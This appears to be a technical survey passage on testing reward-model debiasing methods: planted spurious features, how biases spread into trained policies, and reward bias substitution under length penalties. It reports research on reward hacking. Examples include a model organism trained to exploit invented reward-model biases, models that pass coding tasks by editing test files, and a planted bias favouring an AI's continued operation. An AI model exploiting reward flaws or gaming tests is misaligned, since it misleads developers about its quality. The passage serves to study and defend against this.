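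A strength of 50% means the feature does not predict the winner. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) sets this as the ideal for every spurious feature, and adds that a bias can be stronger within one subject area than across the whole dataset. For example, a phrase could appear in the chosen response in 80% of the affected coding pairs and 20% of the affected chat pairs. With equal numbers of each, the average is 50%, but a reward model could learn to reward the phrase in code and penalise it in chat.

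How easily a method can detect the feature also matters. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes two ways of altering pairs so that a reward model prefers the wrong response. One paraphrases both responses, and the other adds a reassuring sentence to the worse response and a warning to the better one. On safety data with four reward models, a classifier trained on the raw activations distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with 51% to 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and pairs with added sentences with 69% to 79% accuracy. A learned correction then restored the right preference in an average of 36% of the paraphrased pairs and 92% of those with added sentences. The pairs were altered after the reward models had been trained, so these are not planted biases in the usual sense, but the results suggest that a method would look much better in a test that uses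 only fixed phrases than in one that uses reworded text.

What the method's designers know also matters. Wang and colleagues planted a phrase that counts as a tuned bias, because their method needs a label for it. RRM needs no such label, but its designers chose the test themselves. The best way to avoid both problems is to have people other than the method's designers plant the features.

### Planting features blind

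In a blind test, one team plants the features and another debiases the reward model without knowing what they are:

1. The planting team chooses several features and decides how often each appears, how strongly it predicts the label, and whether it goes with quality. It adds a few decoys that appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses.
2. It seals the list, for instance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list.
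3. It prepares two copies of the same preference data, one with the features and one without. The original pairs must not be public, because the other team could then find the features by comparing the texts.
4. The debiasing team receives only the planted copy. It chooses all its settings without the list and hands over a finished reward model.
5. The planting team trains an ordinary reward model on each copy. The one trained without the features is the control.
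6. It opens the list and measures every feature in all three reward models, using counterfactual pairs.

For each feature, the share of the planted bias that the method removed is

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{B_{\text{planted}} - B_{\text{debiased}}}{B_{\text{planted}} - B_{\text{control}}}$$

where $B_{\text{planted}}$ is the bias of the ordinary reward model trained on the planted copy. The control is necessary because a reward model may have an opinion of the feature before anyone plants it. Hahm and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. If the right answer were 50%, ordinary training would have added 26.9 points of bias and RRM would have removed 14.3 of them, or 53%. But the four existing reward models preferred the "AI" version only 20.3% of the time on average, close to GPT-4.1's 20.6%. With 20.3% as the baseline, the planted bias is 56.6 points, and RRM removed just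 25% of it. The four reward models are only a rough control, since they started from different language models and learned from different data.

Experiments on language models have already used parts of this design. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains a model to predict the sentiment of reviews, using training data in which every review that mentions food has a sentiment score of 3 or 4. The test data reverses this pattern, and another model trained on data without the pattern serves as a control. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) tests two policies on three versions of the same multiple-choice questions, with the artifact present, removed, or attached to a wrong option. The drop in accuracy from the second version to the third measures how much a policy relies on the artifact.

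*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a blind step in an audit for spurious features, rather than in a debiasing method. The audit classed a planted token as incidental under two different descriptions and classed two genuine qualities correctly. It also flagged none of 112 other quality criteria. The decoys in the design above serve a similar purpose, since a method that lowers the score of every repeated phrase would also penalise the harmless ones.

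The planting team could also reveal half of the features and seal the rest. The revealed features would be tuned biases and the sealed ones held-out biases, so the team could calculate a transfer ratio. This ratio is hard to interpret for natural biases because they start at very different sizes, as in Chua and colleagues' experiment. The team can adjust planted biases beforehand until an ordinary reward model learns them about equally well.

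### Planted features may be too simple

The main objection to these tests is that planted features are simpler than natural ones. "Sure, here is the response:" is the same string every time, while flattery takes many forms and depends on what the user said. A method might remove the phrase's effect on the reward by learning to ignore one short sequence of words, which would not help with flattery.

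A method that can't remove a fixed phrase may still remove something subtler, though it's plausible to expect otherwise. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests a reward model deliberately corrupted so that a single trigger word reverses its preferences on safety data. The trigger word was the simplest alteration, but the learned correction did worst on it, repairing only 21% of those pairs compared with 27% of the paraphrased ones. A second method, which suppresses selected internal features, did best on the trigger word, repairing 95% of those pairs and 35% of the paraphrased ones.

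A better answer is to plant more complex features. Hahm and colleagues planted nine more biases, including promotion of Tesla, populist propaganda and statements in favour of the AI's own continued operation. Most of these have no fixed wording, so a language model had to detect them. All nine became more common under best-of-N, but the tests of InfoRM, WARM and RRM covered only the keyword.

Experimenters can also plant a natural feature by selecting data instead of editing it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses real restaurant reviews, keeping positive ones that mention the ambience and negative ones that don't. Wang and colleagues filtered Yelp reviews similarly to link positive reviews to a concept such as food. For a reward model, a team could keep more pairs in which the chosen response contains an analogy and fewer in which the rejected response does. There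 would be no inserted text to reveal the feature. But analogies sometimes improve an answer, so the correct preference is no longer certain, and the control model becomes more important.

The most direct check is whether methods that do well on planted features also do well on natural ones. The evidence on length is mixed for RRM. When Liu and colleagues used RRM to choose among 64 responses, the chosen responses averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary reward model. But in the Crome paper's length test, RRM did only slightly better than ordinary training.

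## Following planted biases into the trained policy

Planting a feature in preference data tests whether a reward model learns to reward it. But users only see the policy's outputs, and the policy may never learn a bias that its reward contains. To study how bias passes from reward to policy, researchers can write a bias of known size directly into the reward and observe how the policy behaves.

### The same bonus in eight training runs

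Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a reward that comes from a language model judge. The judge scores each response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers added a second judge that looks for one feature and adds a bonus when it finds it:

$$r = J + \alpha b$$

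Here $J$ is the first judge's score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the feature is worth half the quality scale. The researchers trained the policy only on the total but recorded the two parts separately, so they could tell better answers from answers that merely earned the bonus.

The researchers planted four biases. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower", and the tone bias rewarded good wishes. The self-praise bias rewarded praise of the answer within the answer itself, and the format bias rewarded a fixed structure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions), for a total of eight single-bias runs.

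They defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which the bonus raised the average reward by a set amount and the feature appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The benchmark scores in the table are from IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and from HealthBench for the others.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset step (range over thresholds) | Benchmark score |
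|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| | Tone | Never | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| | Format | Never | – |

All eight rewards had the same amount of bias. An audit with counterfactual pairs would have measured about 0.5 for each, yet two of the biases never appeared in the policy, and the other six took between 68 and 478 steps to appear. The size of a bias in the reward therefore poorly predicts whether or when the policy will show it.

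Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets and lowered scores the most, leaving the policy 9.6 and 11.3 points below the one trained without a planted bias. Both self-praise runs ended below the model's scores before training, which were 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. A test that stopped at step 400 would have found no problem with self-praise on either dataset.

A general benchmark could also have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to open-ended questions, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the exploited features also raise scores from the model that grades the benchmark.

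### Why some biases arrive late or not at all

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. A bonus can affect this comparison only if some of the responses have the feature and others don't. With eight responses per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts will produce an example to reinforce if the policy writes the feature once in 1,000 responses, compared with about a third if it writes the feature once in 20.

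This is probably why two of the biases never spread. Wang and colleagues point out that good wishes are rare in instruction-following tasks, and rigid formats are rare in medical answers. They expect longer training would have brought out both biases, but they did not test this.

For the biases that did spread, they propose that onset depends on whether the feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses by the odds in unsuccessful ones. Within each dataset, biases with lower ratios had later onsets. For VerInstruct, the ratios were 1.09 for lexical, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. With only three biases per dataset, random orderings would fit this pattern in both datasets one time in 36.

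Wang and colleagues say that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures for the two runs they repeated mostly show the opposite. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than lexical on HealthBench, yet its onset came more than 180 steps later. The different datasets may explain this, but if so, comparing the two runs can't support the relationship either.

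After onset, features that are harder to write seem to spread more slowly. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time for the format and at least 95% of the time for the other three. In training, the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, while the lexical feature on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

The experiments with different bonuses also show roughly what a partial correction would achieve. Lowering the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the onset of the lexical bias from step 70 to step 133, and that of the format bias from step 262 to step 316. These figures suggest that a debiasing method that removed 70% of either bias would have delayed its onset by about 60 steps without preventing it.

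These results come from one small policy and involve no debiasing method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares three kinds of remedy on the same base model, using a reward that partly favours sycophancy in medical conversations.

### Fifty invented biases, five of them withheld

Each of Wang and colleagues' runs tracked only the feature planted in it. To test whether a policy that learns to exploit some biases will also exploit others, researchers need a reward with many biases and must test the policy on biases it was not rewarded for exploiting. Marks and colleagues built such a setup in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It produced a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so they can study it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of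 the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) and released the model and its data.

The biases are invented. According to one of them, reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Another has reward models penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The replication planted them as follows:

1. Train the model on synthetic documents that describe 52 such biases as if they were research findings.
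2. Sample six responses to each of many ordinary prompts. For four of them, instruct the model to maximise its reward.
3. Have a language model count the biases that each response could have exploited and did. This count is the reward.
4. Withhold five biases by removing every example in which one of them appeared or could have appeared. The other 46 biases in this stage stay in.
5. Pair the two highest-reward responses to each prompt with the two lowest, and train on the pairs with DPO.

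Sheshadri and colleagues then tested five of the trained biases and all five withheld ones. For each bias, they generated 100 prompts that gave the model an obvious chance to exploit it. For the chocolate bias, for example, one prompt asked for a traditional Caesar salad dressing.

DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the withheld biases. Supervised fine-tuning used the same biases and high-reward responses, but trained the model to imitate those responses without comparing them with worse ones. It increased exploitation of the trained biases, but the withheld ones became less common than they had been after training on the documents alone. The transfer ratio, calculated for exploitation instead of improvement, is therefore positive for DPO and negative for supervised fine-tuning.

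The difference may come from how the researchers withheld the biases. Suppose adding chocolate to recipes is one of the five withheld biases, and the filter misses that a prompt asks for a recipe. The high-reward response to that prompt exploits several other biases but contains no chocolate, so a model that imitates it learns to write recipes without chocolate. In DPO, the low-reward response has no chocolate either, so the model learns nothing about chocolate from the pair and learns only to exploit biases in general. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

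The same problem could make a debiasing method look better than it is. If a team removes every response with the withheld feature and then fine-tunes a policy on the rest, the policy may write the feature less often because the fine-tuning data contains no examples of it. The team could mistake this drop for transfer from the biases it trained against. Comparing the policy with a control trained on the same filtered data, but without the debiasing signal, would reveal the error.

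*BiasFreeBench* (2025) contains a similar comparison for training that reduces social stereotypes. When the training data covered only one type of stereotype, DPO generalised better to the other types than supervised fine-tuning did. DPO on gender data alone did about as well as DPO on all the types, though the gender examples may have been better written or have touched on other stereotypes too.

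### Withheld from the reward but not from the model

The policy got no reward for exploiting the five withheld biases, but it had read documents describing all 52, including one that chocolate supposedly raises the score of a recipe. It only had to learn from the other biases that acting on such descriptions increases reward. The result is therefore evidence that a policy can learn to exploit described biases beyond the ones it was rewarded for, but it provides little evidence about biases that nobody has described.

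Training on documents can change a model's behaviour even without any reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic's Haiku model on texts that said the company's models often exploit flaws in their rewards but showed no examples. The rate of such exploitation on their test tasks rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Texts that claimed the opposite lowered it to 2.9%. Both effects became much weaker after more realistic training.

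Reinforcement learning can make a model act on such descriptions more strongly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. In one set, the automatic grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another party, such as users, preferred loops. The other set reversed the preferences. The difference in how often the two copies wrote comprehensions shows how far the model followed the grader's preference over the other party's.

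For gpt-oss-120b, this difference averaged 33 points. It was 86 points after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model had learned to pass by editing the test files. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the difference from 2 points to 15. Neither model had earned any reward for comprehensions, so learning to exploit one flaw had made both more responsive to what they read about another.

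Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that were absent from the documents. They described each bias in a news article within the prompt, so the model could still read about it before responding. They measured how much more often the model followed a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than when the article attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. This difference grew by 11 points during training in an organism built on Haiku. In the Llama replication, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

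Wang and colleagues' policies, by contrast, were not told about the bonus, so they could pick up a feature only by happening to write it and getting a higher reward. Real policies can acquire biases in both ways. Current language models' training data includes many discussions of reward models that favour length and flattery, but it would not cover an accidental preference for one odd phrase. The same debiasing method may therefore perform differently in a test on length than in a test on a newly planted phrase.

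### Measuring held-out biases in the policy

A test of a debiased reward model should therefore include the policy trained with it, and should measure biases that the debiasing did not target. It needs three policies: the starting one, one trained with the ordinary reward model, and one trained with the debiased reward model for the same number of steps. If $F$ is the share of responses with the feature, the share of the policy drift that debiasing prevented is

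$$\frac{F_{\text{ordinary}} - F_{\text{debiased}}}{F_{\text{ordinary}} - F_{\text{start}}}$$

With invented results for three held-out biases:

| Held-out bias | Starting policy | Ordinary reward model | Debiased reward model | Drift prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 3% | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Three-part format | 10% | 30% | 12% | 90% |
| Good wishes | 2% | 2% | 2% | – |

The last row can't show whether debiasing helped. The debiased policy hardly ever adds good wishes, but neither does the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. To test debiasing here, the team would have to train for longer or choose another bias. It should also measure every policy at several points in training, because a feature that is absent at step 300 may be widespread by step 500.

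The prompts must give each bias a chance to appear. If 2% of ordinary prompts ask for a recipe, a policy that adds chocolate to half of its recipes does so in only 1% of its responses, so an average over all of them would barely change. Højmark and colleagues checked beforehand that their coding tasks regularly produced the styles they wanted to measure. In one of their settings, a style almost never appeared in Kimi K2.5's code, and the results there were too uncertain to interpret.

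Separate prompts for each bias, like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, solve this problem, but they measure how often the policy exploits a bias when the prompt gives it an obvious opportunity. A developer also needs the rate of exploitation on ordinary prompts to know how many users would notice.

One hundred prompts per bias are enough to detect only large changes. If a feature appears in about half the responses, the difference between two policies has a standard error of 7 points, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, that margin falls to about 4 points.

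The team should include features it has no reason to suspect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that scores on a fixed audit distribution can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts training pressure onto another feature.

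## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a penalty on long responses. Its responses became shorter, but it also got more factual questions wrong while sounding slightly more sure of its answers. The researchers call this kind of failure reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias moves the training pressure onto another feature that the reward model favours.

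### Three penalty strengths

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that stayed fixed throughout. The researchers subtracted a penalty from its score $r$ for every token in the response:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda = 8$, the penalty for an extra 100 tokens is 8 points. The researchers did 12 GRPO runs of 600 steps each, using four random seeds for each $\lambda$ value (0, 4 and 8).

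They then gave each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, and asked for a guess and the probability that it was right. Another language model graded the guesses. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged each policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

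| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

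Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 points without a penalty to 43 points at the highest penalty. The policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell, which accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points. Higher stated confidence accounts for the other 4.

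The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. A sample of 1,000 questions would give a margin of only about 3 points, so most of that width must come from differences between the four runs.

The strongest penalty also shortened responses more than was needed to remove the length bias. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by 12 tokens. The weaker penalty, $\lambda = 4$, reversed this and brought the average to 188 tokens, slightly below where it started. The changes in accuracy and confidence at that setting were too small to separate clearly from chance. The clear harm appeared at $\lambda = 8$, which made responses 22 tokens shorter than before training. A developer who wanted only to undo the drift in length would have stopped near $\lambda = 4$.

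### How removing one feature strengthens another

Hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty partly penalises hedging. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to penalise expressions of doubt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest that the length penalty removed a reason to write cautious answers but left the reward for confident ones in place.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses. The reward model gives one point per standard deviation of each feature. If the two features are normally distributed and $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum shifts each feature's average by its own weight in the reward plus the correlation times the other feature's weight.

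| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Confidence only | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 |

The reward for length and the reward for confidence partly cancel each other. Removing the reward for length doubles the shift in confidence, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. Responses also end up shorter than they were at the start, because confident answers are short.

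In general, if the reward model gives length a weight of $a$ and the correlation between the features is $\rho$, removing length from the reward changes the two averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}$$

Dividing the change in confidence by the change in length gives $\rho$, so in this simplified model the transfer ratio for policy drift equals the correlation between the two features in the starting policy's responses. If confident answers had tended to be long, the length correction would have reduced the confidence bias too. Real reward models are not linear, so the correlation is at best a rough guide to a correction's effect.

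The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policies' more confident responses. They also did not count refusals on the TriviaQA questions, and they tested only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. The penalty could have damaged the policy's recall of facts in some other way, and the small rise in confidence could be a separate effect.

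A length penalty doesn't always push a policy towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of penalty on three larger models. Quality still declined late in training, but the remaining problem was needless refusals rather than overconfidence. The evidence consists of examples, with no comparison against policies trained without the penalty.

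*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports milder effects in experiments on maths problems with two other small models. The models took some lazy shortcuts, but the researchers found nothing very concerning, and the written reasoning became more faithful on a test that puts hints in the questions. A program can check most maths answers. If the training used such checks, there was no reward model to push the models towards confident answers.

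### Do shorter responses flatter more?

The direction of substitution depends on how features correlate in real responses. Lamparth and colleagues measured this correlation for length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault, so a response that sided with the poster was probably sycophantic.

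A language model judged whether each response endorsed the author's behaviour. Those that endorsed it were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 109 to 140), or roughly 20 words, after adjusting for the model and the post. By the reasoning above, a length penalty on prompts like these would tend to increase sycophancy.

Other evidence complicates that prediction. In a separate query, the same models gave only a verdict on each post, and verdicts in the author's favour were not reliably associated with the length of the full response. The two measures of sycophancy agreed only 72% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity came to exploit the other more too, which suggests a positive link. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in to a challenge,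 though giving in is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct.

The conference abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a link between length and sycophancy that reverses direction when human and language model judges disagree. The detailed analysis can't show this reversal, because no person labelled the responses. The only human input was the forum's verdict on each post.

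### Success, substitution and overcorrection

To classify what a correction does, Lamparth and colleagues start with a list of features and divide it into relevant and spurious ones. A feature is spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the other listed features are known. Three more definitions complete the framework:

- A reward model's reliance on feature $i$, written $g_i$, is the coefficient of that feature when a team fits the scores on the audit distribution (the fixed responses used to check the model) as a weighted sum of all the listed features.
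- A single-feature correction is any change that brings $g_i$ closer to zero for one spurious feature. The simplest version subtracts $g_i\,\phi_i$ from the score, where $\phi_i$ is the value of the feature.
- The effects of the correction are the differences between two trained policies, $\pi$ with the original reward and $\pi'$ with the corrected one:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

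Here $R$ is the true reward. Both policies start from the same model, so $\Delta_j$ is the difference between their policy drifts in feature $j$. The outcome depends on $\Delta J$ and on whether $\Delta_j$ is zero for every spurious feature that the correction did not target.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
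| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These labels describe only what changed. The GRPO result at $\lambda = 8$ counts as harmful substitution because confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell, whether or not the same pressure caused both. The label also depends on which measure stands in for the true reward, and the same runs would count as neutral substitution if that measure were MMLU.

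The framework treats a fall in another bias the same way as a rise. If a length correction also made a policy less sycophantic and improved its answers, the framework would classify the result as success with side effects, even though a test on held-out biases is meant to detect this kind of transfer. A report should therefore give the sign of every change.

The effect of the same correction can also depend on the audit distribution used to fit it. In a simulation with a reward that curves with length, Lamparth and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 1.0 on audit responses of the policy's usual length, and −1.4 on much shorter ones. Correcting with the first coefficient lowered the true reward, while correcting with the second raised it.

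### What audit scores can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution alone can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward. The result applies to ranking accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench.

The proof constructs four cases in which everything on the audit side is identical and only the starting policy differs. With names added to its three features, the reward model's score is length plus confidence plus accuracy, and the true reward is accuracy alone. The correction removes length. On the audit distribution the three features are uncorrelated, and the original scores, corrected scores and true rewards are the same in all four cases, so any score based on them must be the same too. But the starting policies write responses in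 which the features go together differently. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for drift gives:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

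The proof allows any value between 0 and 0.5 in place of 0.2. In the case labelled harmful substitution, the correction reduces both biases, but accuracy falls because the starting policy's longer answers tended to be more accurate. This fits the definition of harmful substitution, though most people would call it overcorrection. If the correlation with confidence were negative, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still work.

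The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common, so audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's RewardBench accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

A team can also get around the theorem if it knows $\beta$ and the audit responses come from the starting policy. It can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised for each prompt. The estimate becomes unreliable if training leads the policy to responses that were rare in the sample, which is when exploitation is most worrying.

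According to a second theorem, a team can identify the outcome if it has outputs from the policies trained with and without the correction, the true reward for those outputs, and the division of features into relevant and spurious. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the team could then calculate the quantities that define the outcomes. The conditions are hard to meet in practice because nobody can observe the true reward directly, and a list of spurious features can't include biases that nobody has thought of.

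### Length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a small Llama model and used each reward model to select the best one, before and after the correction. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and maths problems from GSM8K.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* fits a trend of score against length and subtracts it. This correction worked very well by its own standard, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, measured over all responses together. But the results were much worse among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N compares.

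| Reward model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | .168 | .048 | .297 | .015 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −.061 | −.099 | .030 | .146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | .134 | −.065 | .022 | .112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | .065 | −.138 | −.005 | .134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | .088 | −.228 | −.024 | .074 |

For the four newer reward models, the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval and from 0.02 to 0.12 on GSM8K. Three of them went from scoring longer answers higher on AlpacaEval to scoring shorter ones higher.

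A correction can remove the overall correlation between length and reward but create one within prompts. Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's scores, but the model scores essays higher than answers to short questions.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Short question | 200 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Essay | 400 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
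| Essay | 500 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Across all four responses, the score rises by 0.006 points per word. Subtracting that trend brings the overall correlation between score and length to zero, but the shorter response to each prompt then scores 0.6 points higher than the longer one. On GSM8K, the correction instead left a preference for longer answers. That would happen if harder problems have longer solutions with lower scores, because the overall trend would then slope downwards and removing it would reward length.

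The correction had a small and mixed effect on the chosen responses. A language model compared the AlpacaEval choices before and after the correction, with an adjustment for length. The corrected choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time, significantly less than half for two reward models and significantly more for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the Allen Institute model and changed by less than a point for the rest. Lamparth and colleagues used the correction at its default strength, so tuning the strength might have helped.

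The linear correction by Fein and colleagues, which is based on long and short responses to the same prompt, again reduced length bias within prompts on AlpacaEval. Its choices won more than half of the comparisons for four of the five reward models. It did worst on the Allen Institute model, the only one that preferred shorter answers before the correction. Lamparth and Fein helped design both the correction and the re-test.

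The re-tests measured only length, so they can't show whether either correction caused substitution. They do show that a correction can pass an audit and still leave a length bias in the comparisons that matter for selection. Something similar happens in DPO, where the policy implies a reward for each response. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) found that this implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on ordinary preference data. On responses from policies trained with a length penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the reward's variance in 11 of 12 settings.

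### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training. None reported enough to show that its correction was a clean success.

| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the effects on other spurious features are largely unknown | 12 |
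| The effect of the correction on quality was not measured separately | 13 |

For two of the five works in which quality fell, the evidence comes from the re-tests, not the original papers. A third work is a comparison in which Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced preference data so that longer responses won less often. The resulting policy's responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, and the policy lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%.

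RRM and Crome are among the 12. Liu and colleagues tracked the length of the policy's responses for RRM. Srivastava and colleagues tracked length and refusals for Crome, and found that responses chosen by best-of-N selection refused harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 points more often with Crome than with the ordinary reward model. None of the 30 works measured the confidence stated in a policy's outputs, which is the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

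The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that most corrections fail. Many of these papers predate this standard, and some methods don't target a single feature, so the framework fits them only loosely. Still, a developer can't tell from the published results whether a length correction has made a policy more confident or more sycophantic.

### A checklist for policy drift

The recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* can be turned into a procedure for testing a corrected reward model:

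1. Before training, list the features to measure. The minimum is length, confidence and sycophancy, and the list should also include formatting, hedging, refusals and any held-out biases. An automated search for biases can suggest more.
2. Choose two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.
3. Optimise each starting policy against both the original and the corrected reward model, using best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning.
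4. Measure every listed feature in the outputs, and report each change with its sign and margin of error.
5. Measure quality on several tasks, with a judge or answer key that is independent of the reward model.
6. Report the standard deviation of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
7. If quality falls, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction.
8. Fit the correction on a second audit distribution, for example one labelled by people instead of a language model, and check that the outcome is the same.

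Best-of-N takes the least compute of the ways to carry out step 3, because the team can sample the responses once and score them with both reward models. But it can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning requires 16 runs to test two starting policies with two reward models, using four seeds for each combination. The GRPO experiment used a single starting policy, so it would not pass its own researchers' checklist.

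Step 6 matters because the scale of the scores affects reinforcement learning but not ranking accuracy. If a correction halves every difference in score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled. It then drifts less in every feature, which a team could mistake for successful debiasing. A correction can also widen the spread of the scores if the feature it removes was partly cancelling the others. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread makes the comparison fairer.

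The weaker corrections in step 7 help explain a loss of quality. If removing half of the length term improves the answers and removing all of it makes them worse, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also lowers quality, length probably helped predict which answers were better. The GRPO experiment included a weaker penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy was no higher with it than without a penalty.

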